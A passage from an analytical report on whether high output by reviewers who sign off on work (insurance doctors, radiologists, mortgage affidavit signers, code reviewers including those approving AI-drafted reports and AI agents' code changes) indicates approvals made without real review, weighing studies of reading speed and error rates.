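Cigna also recorded how fast its doctors handled cases they reviewed one at a time. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, examined the monthly spreadsheets, or dashboards, the company shared with more than 70 doctors. Each type of case had a "handle time". For a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment, it was four minutes.

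Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the journalists tried to reproduce it. They multiplied the number of cases of each type by the handle time for that type, added the results and divided by the hours the doctor had worked. By this formula, a doctor who decided 1,680 prior authorisations in 160 hours would score 70%, because 1,680 cases at four minutes each take 112 hours. The formula gave the exact score for 87% of the doctors and came within two percentage points for all but one of the rest.

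This score inverts the floor test's ratio and uses Cigna's handle time in place of the floor time. High scores can help a supervisor find doctors who work too fast to review properly, but Cigna used a low score to pressure a doctor who worked slowly.

Debby Day had reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years. She told the journalists she checked medical records closely because the nurses who prepared her cases made mistakes. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the patient's injury was in the hip. In October 2020 Cigna placed Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median for its doctors, and warned that she could lose her job. Day and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell them.

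Day and another former Cigna doctor said some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial, a practice they knew as "click and close". Cigna replied that it was unaware of the term, would not tolerate such behaviour and expected thorough, independent reviews. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and disputed the accuracy of the journalists' copy of the dashboard.

The two sides also disagreed about what the figures meant. Day and others understood the handle time as the most they should spend on a case, while Cigna called it the average time its doctors took. The company said the score compared time spent on medical judgments with time spent on meetings, training and other work. A median just above 70% fits that account, because a doctor who works at average speed and spends 30% of the month on other duties would score 70%. But a doctor who spends every hour on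 cases and takes longer than average on each could get the same score.

Cigna's account of how it used the dashboard is less convincing. It told the journalists that it did not use the dashboard to evaluate doctors' performance. It later said that managers might discuss a doctor's figures if they differed greatly from colleagues' figures. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager had told her that transaction volume, which the dashboard tracked, was one factor in pay rises, bonuses and stock awards. When an employer rewards volume, high output may reflect what the employer asked for, as it did under Robodebt.

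### A settlement over keystroke records

In another case, lawyers used timing records against a radiologist who had clearly opened the images. A 64-year-old man on blood thinners hit his head on a filing cabinet. The radiologist who read his CT scans reported scalp swelling but allegedly missed bleeding beneath the skull, and the man died after a hospital sent him home. The family's lawyer obtained a record of every keystroke the radiologist made that day, which showed 6 minutes and 27 seconds spent on 691 images, or just over half a second per image.

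The parties settled for $2 million, so no jury decided whether the reading had been too fast. The ACR Bulletin (2020), a magazine of the American College of Radiology, reports that the record helped the lawyer negotiate a larger settlement.

Michael Raskin, a radiologist and lawyer, argues in the magazine that time per image is a misleading measure. Radiologists scroll through a scan as if watching a film, looking for changes, and do not spend equal time on each image. Some images show the same part of the body from another angle or in thinner slices. Raskin adds that there is no standard for how long a reading should take, and that careful radiologists also miss things.

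His objection is persuasive. A scan with twice as many images of the same head does not necessarily take twice as long to read, so dividing the reading time by the number of images can make an ordinary reading look reckless. But the objection would not justify Radiologist A's sign-off, which took 16 seconds for the whole scan and the draft report together.

The keystroke record shows that the radiologist spent more than six minutes with the images, which is good evidence that some review took place. Without evidence of how long this radiologist usually took over similar scans, the record can't settle the lawyer's complaint that the review was careless. The missed bleeding doesn't settle it either, because a slower reader might have missed it too.

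### Mortgage affidavits and Pap smears

In 2010 a scandal over unread paperwork halted many home repossessions in the United States. In many states a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and it usually supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims to know the facts. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month and signed affidavits without personal knowledge of what they stated. The practice became known as robo-signing.

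Signing 10,000 documents in a 220-hour month leaves 79 seconds for each. That might be enough time to read a short form, but not to check it against a borrower's loan records. Stephan's own testimony made it unnecessary to establish the exact minimum time a review would take.

GMAC called the problem a procedural fault and maintained that the information about the loans was accurate. Even where that was true, the affidavits misled the courts, which had relied on the signer's sworn statement that he or she knew the facts. In 2012 GMAC's parent company and four other large mortgage companies reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It covered robo-signing and other failures in the companies' treatment of borrowers.

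In a Pap smear, a technician examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for signs of cancer. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that laboratories were missing cancers while overworked technicians, some of them paid per slide, rushed through large numbers of samples. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which led to a legal limit on how many slides a technician could examine.

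Under the resulting regulations, a technician may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many. That is an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Laws rarely set a minimum time like this, though a technician could still rush some slides.

The regulations also require laboratories to set a personal limit for each technician, based on performance, and forbid laboratories from treating 100 slides as a target. A technician who stays under the limit can still be inaccurate, so laboratories must also re-examine a sample of the slides that technicians judged normal. The comparison with sign-off is imperfect because these technicians did the first examination themselves rather than approving someone else's draft.

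### Why the cases cannot give a false-alarm rate

Investigators in these cases checked signatures against the images opened, or the time spent against the work required. None of the cases depended on a sudden jump in output, so investigators did not need to know how much Reddy or Radiologist A had signed in earlier years. The cases therefore support the floor test and the use of access logs, but they provide almost no evidence for or against the change test.

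These cases also became public for reasons that make them unrepresentative. Insiders reported The Radiology Group because they believed its reviews were not real, and journalists investigated Cigna after former employees described its system. In the keystroke case, a patient had died, and Raskin doubts that lawyers would bring up a radiologist's speed if there had been no error. A manager who checks an unusually fast reviewer and finds careful work has no reason to report it to a prosecutor or a journalist.

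Suppose investigators expose 20 reviewers with very high output who signed work unread. If only 25 reviewers in the field had output that high, and the other five were careful, a supervisor who suspected all 25 would be right 80% of the time. If 2,000 reviewers had output that high, and the other 1,980 were careful, the supervisor would be right 1% of the time. The same 20 cases would appear in the news either way. To tell these situations apart, someone has to select reviewers by output alone and re-examine their work to find how many signed it unread.

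## Radiology: reading speed and missed findings

Radiology software records when a radiologist signs each report, and a later scan or a second reader sometimes reveals a finding the radiologist missed. Researchers can therefore compare reading speed with error rates. In nearly all of these studies, they assume that the radiologists looked at the images, so the results are evidence about whether faster review is less careful, not about whether any review took place.

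### When researchers made radiologists hurry

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey, which Keen describes in *The tradeoff dilemma* (2015). Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five experienced radiologists to read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They established each radiologist's normal reading time, which averaged 10 minutes 9 seconds per scan. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and a different 12, of similar difficulty, in half the time. The radiologists used their usual workstations and dictation software, and another radiologist checked their reports.

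The five radiologists had 6 major misses in 60 readings at normal speed and 16 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. Five of the 16 misses were in the simplest group of scans, so the misses at double speed were not limited to subtle findings in complicated patients.

The experiment is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to about 30 percentage points. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 60 readings at each speed as independent when only five people made them. Two of the five made more mistakes than their colleagues at both speeds, so five other people might have produced quite different totals.

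The experiment forced radiologists to read faster, which is more like a hospital setting a higher target or telling them to clear a backlog than a radiologist choosing to speed up. As Sokolovskaya's team pointed out, a radiologist under pressure can put a difficult scan aside until they are less tired, but the experiment set a time for every scan. The radiologists also wrote their own reports, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone speeds up because a good draft has saved them dictation. And it tested only a doubling of speed, a much larger change than most supervisors will see.

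Even the hurried radiologists had about five minutes per scan, and most of their readings had no major misses. A supervisor who finds a serious miss in a fast radiologist's work therefore can't conclude that the radiologist never looked at the scan.

### CT colonography

Records of ordinary work cover far more scans, but nobody controlled the reading speed. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) studied 5,191 CT scans of the bowel read by seven radiologists at two British hospitals. The radiologists were looking mainly for cancers and polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers checked whether a later endoscopy or operation had confirmed each finding.

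They compared how long each radiologist spent on scans that he or she reported as normal. This is sensible, since a radiologist who finds a polyp also has to measure and describe it, so good readers could otherwise look slow because they find more polyps.

Among seven radiologists, those who took longer found more polyps. Each 16% of extra time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate. This probably means one percentage point, for example from 10% to 11%, since the radiologists' rates ranged from 7.8% to 16.3%. Confirmation rates for suspected polyps showed no clear link with time, so the slower radiologists do not seem to have found more just by reporting more doubtful cases. But with so few radiologists, one or two unusually good slow readers could have produced much of the pattern.

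Radiologists at one of the two hospitals averaged 17.4 minutes on a normal scan, and those at the other averaged 34.6. Yet polyps or cancer were confirmed in 12.2% of patients at the faster hospital, against 9.5% at the slower one. A simple comparison can be misleading because the hospitals had different software and ways of working, and may have had different patients. Obaro and colleagues therefore compared each radiologist's time with the average at the same hospital.

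The study also found that detection fell over the day. Of the first scans that radiologists read each day, 12.3% led to a confirmed polyp or cancer. From the fifth scan onwards, the figure was 7.6%, a fall of about 40%. Detection fell at both hospitals, but only radiologists at the faster one sped up during the day. If fatigue was the cause, radiologists at the slower hospital became less careful without reading any faster, and a supervisor tracking their time per decision would not have noticed. Radiologists may instead have read some urgent cases first, although both hospitals normally reported scans in date order.

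The study provides no evidence about nominal review because of how it measured reading time. The researchers used the gap between one signed report and the next, and they discarded gaps of less than 5 minutes on the assumption that the radiologist had read the scan earlier. That is reasonable for studying real readings, but it would also remove any scan that a radiologist signed without looking.

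Obaro and colleagues recommend at least 20 minutes per scan and no more than four scans in a row without a break. They point to a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors who took less than six minutes to withdraw the camera had less than half the detection rate of slower colleagues. Many colonoscopy services in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States now use withdrawal time in normal examinations as a measure of quality. The proposed 20 minutes has a weaker basis, because it was the average time for the first scan of the day at the faster hospital, so many readings must have taken less.

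### Errors in brain and spine scans

Findings on neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain, head, neck and spine, are less consistent. Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, examined 254 errors at an American medical centre. In 190, the radiologist did not notice the abnormality (a perception error). In the other 64, the radiologist saw it but misjudged what it was (an interpretation error). Radiologists averaged 6.01 cases an hour on shifts with a perception error and 5.03 on shifts with an interpretation error.

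This fits the idea that people overlook more when they hurry. But the researchers had no error-free scans for comparison, so they could not show that faster shifts produced more errors overall. The type of scan may also explain some of the difference. Interpretation errors made up a larger share of the errors on MRI than on CT, and shifts with a lot of MRI would tend to be slower because each MRI scan has more sets of images to read.

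Another group compared whole shifts at a different centre, using records from 2014 to 2020. Shifts with a documented error averaged 46.6 scans, compared with 34.1 for shifts without one. This gap is weaker evidence against heavy workloads than it looks, because most of it would appear even if workload had no effect. A shift of 60 scans has twice as many chances to include an error as a shift of 30. If every scan carried the same small risk, the average size of a shift with an error would be roughly the ordinary average plus the variance divided by that average. With a standard deviation of 18.6 scans, that is 34.1 + 18.6²/34.1, or about 44.

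Dividing errors by scans avoids this problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) did this with the same database in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* and found 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.6 on larger shifts. The rate reached 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 scans, which is 2.26 times the lowest rate (the paper calls this "226% higher"). It fell to 2.07 on shifts of more than 90 scans, but few shifts were that large.

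These figures are better evidence that errors rise with workload than that errors rise with reading speed. Shifts lasted from 6 to 12 hours and the analysis did not adjust for length, so radiologists may have read more scans in some shifts because they worked longer, not faster. The analysis did not adjust for case mix either. If busy shifts contained more simple scans, as the researchers suspect, the real effect of workload could be larger than measured. The database also recorded only a fraction of errors. Its overall rate was 2.36 per 1,000, while other studies put major errors at 20 to 60 per 1,000 readings.

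### Comparing a radiologist's errors with their other work

Two studies matched errors with correct reports by the same radiologist, and neither found that the errors came from quicker readings. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes a comparison, also drawn from Ivanovic's database, of 564 scans with errors and 1,019 without. The scans with errors took slightly longer to read (16.3 minutes against 14.8) and came from slightly busier shifts (an average of 50 scans against 45.4). The workload gap is much smaller than in the comparison of whole shifts, as expected from the arithmetic above. The researchers suggest that difficult scans and interruptions may explain the longer times.

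AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a similar comparison by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at a London teaching hospital. He matched each of 57 reports that had failed to mention an abnormality with a randomly chosen error-free report by the same person, on the same kind of scan, at about the same time of day. CT reports with a missed abnormality took an average of 25.8 minutes, compared with 25.0 for the error-free ones. X-ray reports took 1.2 and 1.0 minutes, respectively.

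Lazic found no significant difference in reading time, but his samples were too small to rule out a large one. He had only 27 pairs of CT scans, and the times varied widely. His figures are compatible with readings that missed a finding taking anywhere from about 8 minutes less to nearly 10 minutes more than the other readings.

### Why the results conflict

Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin, both radiologists, reviewed the research on reading speed and accuracy in 2019 and concluded that nobody had established a credible link between the two. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, they objected that many studies used few radiologists and few scans, and that it is hard to separate the effect of speed from those of fatigue, distractions and the length of the working day. They also noted that radiologists tend to read faster and more accurately when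 they have specialist training in the type of scan.

These are good objections, and most of them apply to the later studies too. They weaken the evidence that reading speed affects accuracy, but they don't show that it has no effect. Muroff and Berlin therefore went further than their objections support when they wrote that many factors affect accuracy and "the speed of interpretation is not one of them". Sokolovskaya's experiment, though small, did find an effect.

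The conflict makes more sense once we distinguish comparing different radiologists from comparing the same radiologist at different speeds. Suppose a specialist reads a certain type of scan in 6 minutes and misses 2% of important findings, while a generalist takes 12 minutes and misses 4%. Comparing the two would suggest that faster readers are better. But if a hospital made the specialist finish in 3 minutes, the specialist might miss 5%. Muroff and Berlin may well be right that speed is a poor way to tell good radiologists from bad ones, but that would not make it safe to hurry either group.

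Comparing scans read by the same radiologist controls for skill but not for the difficulty of the scan. Hard scans take longer to read and are easier to get wrong, so errors can be more common among slow readings even if hurrying is harmful. The comparison also hides the effect of a radiologist's general pace, because someone who rushes every scan will be fast on both the ones they get wrong and the ones they get right.

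Sokolovskaya's experiment is the closest match to a jump in throughput because both involve a change in one person's pace, but the comparison holds only if the work stays the same. A radiologist who goes from 40 scans a day to 80 of similar difficulty, with the same hours and tools, is doing roughly what the experiment required. A supervisor would have good reason to check those reports for extra misses. If the radiologist has moved from complex cancer scans to routine X-rays, the experiment is little help in predicting how many findings they will miss.

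### Typical reading times

To apply the floor test to a radiologist, a supervisor needs to know how long a reading takes. Published averages vary widely, even for the same kind of image. Lazic's error-free X-rays took about a minute each. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues found that X-ray reports at a 12-hospital American health system took just over three minutes before its radiologists began using AI drafts.

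The table gives averages for readings without AI. The breast-screening times come from earlier research cited in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*. The time to read a CT scan for blood clots in the lungs comes from a three-centre study, *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*.

| Examination | Average time | Source |
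|---|---|---|
| Screening mammogram | 35 and 76 seconds (two studies) | *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* |
| X-ray, London | 1.0 minute | AuntMinnieEurope |
| X-ray, United States | 3.2 minutes | Huang and colleagues |
| Breast tomosynthesis (a layered mammogram) | 2.8 minutes | *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* |
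| CT for clots in the lungs | 5.3 minutes | *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* |
| CT of the abdomen and pelvis | 10.2 minutes | Keen |
| CT colonography, normal result | 17.4 and 34.6 minutes (two hospitals) | Obaro and colleagues |
| CT, various types, London | 25.0 minutes | AuntMinnieEurope |

These times are averages, not minimums. In some laboratory tests, radiologists detected cancers on chest X-rays about as well after four seconds as with unlimited time, though they missed more when they had a second or less. Clinical work takes longer because the radiologist must look for more than one disease and then write or check a report.

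Professional bodies have set workload limits, but these are also well above the floor. Ivanovic and colleagues cite British guidance from 2012 that allows up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two if they are complex, and Japanese guidance from 2022 that allows up to four examinations an hour. The American College of Radiology has issued no such limit.

The averages still help in judging extreme cases. Radiologist A of The Radiology Group took 16 seconds for his approval, less than a thirtieth of the average time for a scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Sokolovskaya's hurried readers had about 19 times as long as he did, although they also had to dictate their reports.

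*Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, a survey of radiologists, also notes that other tasks and switching between tasks can take up to half of their working time. A radiologist who signs 60 reports in eight hours may therefore have spent only four minutes on each, rather than eight. Output could rise suddenly just because someone else has taken over tasks such as answering the phone, leaving the radiologist more time to read.

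### Mammography screening with AI

Experiments with AI show that radiologists' output can rise a great deal without their missing more disease. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

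The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the screen-reading workload by 44%, while the number of cancers detected at screening rose by 29%.

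The main test of safety was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due. Finding more cancers at screening was not enough, because some of them might never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval excludes anything larger. It still includes increases of up to 18%, so the result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

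Screening with AI also found more of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel took this as a sign of real benefit rather than the detection of harmless disease.

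Whether such a change looks like a jump depends on what the organisation counts. With 44% less reading per woman, the same radiologists could screen 79% more women in the same time without reading any mammogram faster. The increase would show up in the number of women screened per radiologist, but might not show up in the number of mammograms read per hour.

MASAI is strong evidence against assuming that higher output means worse decisions. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because it measured the whole system's results. If a few radiologists had barely looked at the low-risk mammograms, the AI and more careful colleagues could have kept the average results good.

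### Reports drafted by AI

Reviewing AI-drafted reports is closer to ordinary sign-off. Huang and colleagues studied a system that drafts reports on X-rays. They compared 11,980 reports that radiologists prepared using the system with 11,980 that the same radiologists wrote just before they started using it. The average time per report fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, a reduction of 15.5%. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no such change over the same period.

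Other radiologists then judged 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and they found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. These additions are too rare to prove much, the reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, and the study did not randomly assign the drafts. Still, the blinded comparison makes a large loss of quality unlikely.

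A time saving of this size is hard to detect from output alone. It would let a radiologist go from signing 40 reports a day to about 47. With the daily variation assumed in the earlier control-chart example, a simple three-sigma chart would take about 53 working days on average to flag the increase.

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, found a much larger change at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays without AI. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again using software that proposed findings, which they accepted or rejected to build the report. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the software classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

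Some of this gain may come from the study's design. The radiologists had seen the same X-rays a month earlier, they had to use the reporting tool, and the two sessions used different computer systems to record the times. The study shows that AI can produce a large jump in speed, but the researchers did not measure accuracy, so it does not establish whether the jump is harmless.

The researchers argue that the radiologists stayed alert, because they removed at least one of the software's findings in 46.7% of cases. This is good evidence that they reviewed what the software proposed, but much weaker evidence that they reviewed the X-rays it classed as normal, which usually had no findings to remove. On those X-rays, a radiologist could show independent judgment only by adding a finding, and radiologists did this in just 3.1% of all cases. Like a low override rate, that figure is hard to interpret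 without knowing how much the software missed.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, which used four months of system logs from 11 radiologists, also found that the time saved came from normal chest X-rays. With AI, the radiologists read these faster but spent about as long as before on abnormal ones. The paper suggests that an AI result with no suspicious findings made the radiologists more confident, while a suspicious one gave them something to check.

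AI does not always save time, so a department can't assume that a new tool explains a jump in output. Sridharan and colleagues cite one trial in which AI did not significantly affect the efficiency of reading chest X-rays, and a prostate MRI study in which it slowed the process. Ciccone, Garofano and colleagues (2025), however, reviewed 23 studies in *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* and found reductions in reporting time of up to 56%.

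Good report quality after a jump in output does not prove that radiologists checked the AI drafts, because the drafts may be nearly as good as their own reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study that compared radiologists' chest X-ray reports with reports written by AI alone. Reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports had missed a finding.

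Radiologists' edits to the drafts are better evidence of whether they read them than the quality of the final reports is. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the edits to a typical chest report amounted to 31% of the words in the draft, compared with 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits may have been stylistic, but people who signed without reading would not have made them.

### When the AI is wrong

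The gains in these studies are averages, which can hide poor performance on the cases where human review matters most. In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, wrong suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate. This finding and the MASAI results can both be true.

Suppose a radiologist working alone is right 80% of the time. With AI suggestions, the radiologist is right 90% of the time when the suggestion is correct and 40% when it is wrong. If 95% of suggestions are correct, overall accuracy rises to 87.5%, even though a wrong suggestion halves the radiologist's accuracy. AI would lower overall accuracy only if fewer than 80% of its suggestions were correct.

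The experiment's accuracy figures don't show whether the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions also read faster. The answer may depend on the type of mistake. When AI marks a healthy area as suspicious, the radiologist has something specific to examine, and the logs of chest X-ray reading suggest that this takes time. When AI overlooks a tumour and classes the image as normal, the radiologist sees the same result as for a healthy patient. In the Singapore study, images with that result had a median reading time of 12 seconds. A radiologist misled in this way would probably spend about as long on the image as on a healthy one, so the time log would not reveal the error.

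## Code review: time spent reading changes

Before a programmer's change becomes part of a shared program, a colleague usually reviews it. The programmer submits the change with a summary and often a description of how they tested it. The reviewer sees the added and deleted lines highlighted, comments on them, and may ask for revisions. Once the reviewer approves, the programmer can merge the change into the main code. The code-sharing site GitHub calls a proposed change a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

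Approving a code change is a sign-off much like a radiologist's, but review software often keeps a fuller record of what happened before the approval. It stores the size of the change, every comment and every revision, and some tools also log how long the reviewer had the change on screen.

### Lines read per hour

The best-known figures on reading speed come from the network equipment company Cisco. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to its MeetingPlace conferencing software. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines of code, according to an article in CM Crossroads by SmartBear, the company that ran the study. The developers used SmartBear's review tool, and SmartBear published the results in a free book. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, was wary of the book for that reason and thought it read a bit like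 a sales pitch.

Conley quotes the finding that when reviewers covered more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend on the number of lines. Suppose two reviewers each find four defects in an hour, one in a change of 200 lines and the other in a change of 800. The second went four times as fast and found a quarter as many defects per line. That reviewer may have missed some defects, or the longer change may have been simple code with few to find.

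*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, by developers who had recorded their own working time and defects. Review speed mattered even after controlling for the developer's ability and other differences. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects. However, these developers were reviewing their own code, so the study is evidence about careful reading and not about approving a colleague's work.

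At 400 words a minute, a person reads a ten-word line in 1.5 seconds and could read 2,400 lines an hour without skipping any, so neither rate is a floor time. Someone reading that fast would probably miss a lot, but a supervisor who treated 400 lines an hour as the limit would wrongly accuse people who had read every line.

### Eyeball Time at Meta

In 2021 Meta studied how long its engineers waited for reviews, and it described the work in an engineering post the following year. Its main measure, Time In Review, is the total time a change spends waiting for a reviewer to act. The median was a few hours, but the slowest quarter of changes could take as much as a day. Engineers whose slowest changes took longest were the least satisfied with the process, so Meta set out to shorten those waits.

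Reviewers can shorten the wait for a review by approving changes without reading them. To guard against this, Meta also tracked Eyeball Time, the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. It expected this figure to fall if rubber-stamping increased.

One of the new features was a queue that offered reviewers another change they were likely to want to review after they finished one. Review actions per day, which include comments as well as approvals, rose by 17% overall. Engineers who used the queue performed 44% more actions than the average reviewer, but keen reviewers may have been more likely to use it.

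Better routing can produce a rise like that by reducing the time people spend looking for their next review, even if they don't read any faster. This is plausible, but the post gives no Eyeball Time result for the queue to confirm it.

Randomised trials provide better evidence that Meta could speed up reviews without hurrying reviewers. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy for changes sent to a whole team, where each member might leave the review to someone else. The software assigned each such change to one of the three most suitable reviewers, chosen at random. In a trial covering 12,500 authors, Time In Review fell by 11.6%, and the researchers did not find that reviewers rushed. In an earlier trial on 82,000 changes, a better system for suggesting reviewers did not significantly reduce viewing time either.

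Timestamps alone can't separate waiting from reading. If a change waits five hours and the reviewer then reads it for ten minutes, the record shows a 310-minute review. Cutting the wait to one hour reduces that to 70 minutes, even though the reviewer reads just as carefully.

### What viewing time catches and misses

Viewing time is most useful for finding approvals by people who barely looked at the change. Rigby and colleagues note that SmartBear's tool has recorded it since 2006 to identify reviewers who spent too little time for the size of the change. It works best when measured separately for each reviewer. If one person reads a change for 20 minutes and two others approve it at a glance, the total is still about 20 minutes.

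The measure can also be wrong about an individual reviewer. Like any access log, it may include time when nobody is reading, and it may leave out time that a careful reviewer spends testing a copy of the change on their own computer.

Reviews can also become more thorough without taking much longer. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* reports a randomised trial at Meta of more than 15,000 changes, all from the 5% most likely to cause a defect. For some of them, the software assigned an extra expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval. Reviewers commented more, authors revised more, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. Part of the fall in risk may have come from authors adding a way to switch the new code off, which also cleared the warning.

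A stable viewing time can be misleading if changes are growing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Reviewers who spent as long on each change as before would have about half as much time per line. Developers also produced 51% more changes a month, and Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. If both averages apply to the same changes, each developer produced about three times as many lines, and reviewers would need about three times as many hours to read them all at the old speed.

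### Changes that software approves

Meta's reviewers fell behind. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours dropped, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves some changes without any human reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them.

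The rules depend on where a change came from:

- **Fixed scripts.** Engineers vet a script once, for example one that reorganises imports, and RADAR then accepts the changes it makes.
- **AI agents.** Many agents work from standard prompts. A prompt qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and engineers rarely rejected or reverted (undid) them. Each prompt also has a daily limit.
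- **People.** The author must have a suitable role, and by default the change must be among the 5% that a risk model rates safest.

An agent's change must rank among the safest 50% by risk if it came from a trusted prompt, or the safest 20% otherwise. RADAR excludes open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting controls. A language model then reads each change and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that every part is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code. An engineer can still reject an agent's change during a delay after approval.

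Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR was built to select the safest changes, so these results don't show that it reviews better than people do. To find out, Meta would have to send eligible changes at random to RADAR or to a person, which it did not do. The results suggest that many changes can safely go without human review.

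The paper also claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX, a company that studies developer productivity, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of roughly 70%.

RADAR's approvals are not nominal review, since nobody claims to have read the changes. But RADAR makes human reviewers' output harder to interpret. Once it handles the easy changes, the remaining ones should take longer to review, so a careful reviewer's throughput should fall. If throughput doesn't fall, the reviewer may be reading less closely, even without a jump in output.

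### Longer waits and skipped reviews

Elsewhere, too, overload has mostly shown up as longer queues and missing reviews. The largest figures come from *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) by Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work. It draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when developers used AI tools least with the two when they used them most.

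Median time in review rose by 441.5%, so a task that once spent two hours in review would now spend almost 11. The number of changes merged with no human or AI review rose by 31.3%. Incidents per merged change more than tripled, but the average change was also 51.3% larger, and Faros has not yet checked how much of the increase in incidents this explains.

These figures need some caution, partly because Faros sells into this market, as *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which favours large changes. The comparison also has no control group, so anything else that changed over the two years could have contributed.

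The two main figures also measure less than they seem to. Faros thinks reviewers are working harder to fix poor code, but its review times come from systems that track each task's stage, so they include hours when a task was waiting and nobody was reading it. Faros also doesn't say what share of changes were merged without review. Developers merged 16.2% more changes each, so if the 31.3% is a rise in the number of unreviewed merges, their share rose by only about 13%.

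Despite these doubts, the pattern matters for anyone who uses reviewer output to detect nominal review. Reviewers in these companies seem to be taking longer, so a supervisor looking for unusually fast approvals might find none. Changes that skip review don't appear in any reviewer's output, so an organisation has to find them by counting merges without approval.

### Who reviews code written by AI agents

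Public records on GitHub let researchers study the same problem without relying on a vendor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. People took part in reviewing only 16%, and AI reviewers handled the rest alone.

The difference from human-written changes in the same projects is much smaller than this apparent collapse of human review suggests. The table gives percentages of all pull requests, calculated from the study's counts.

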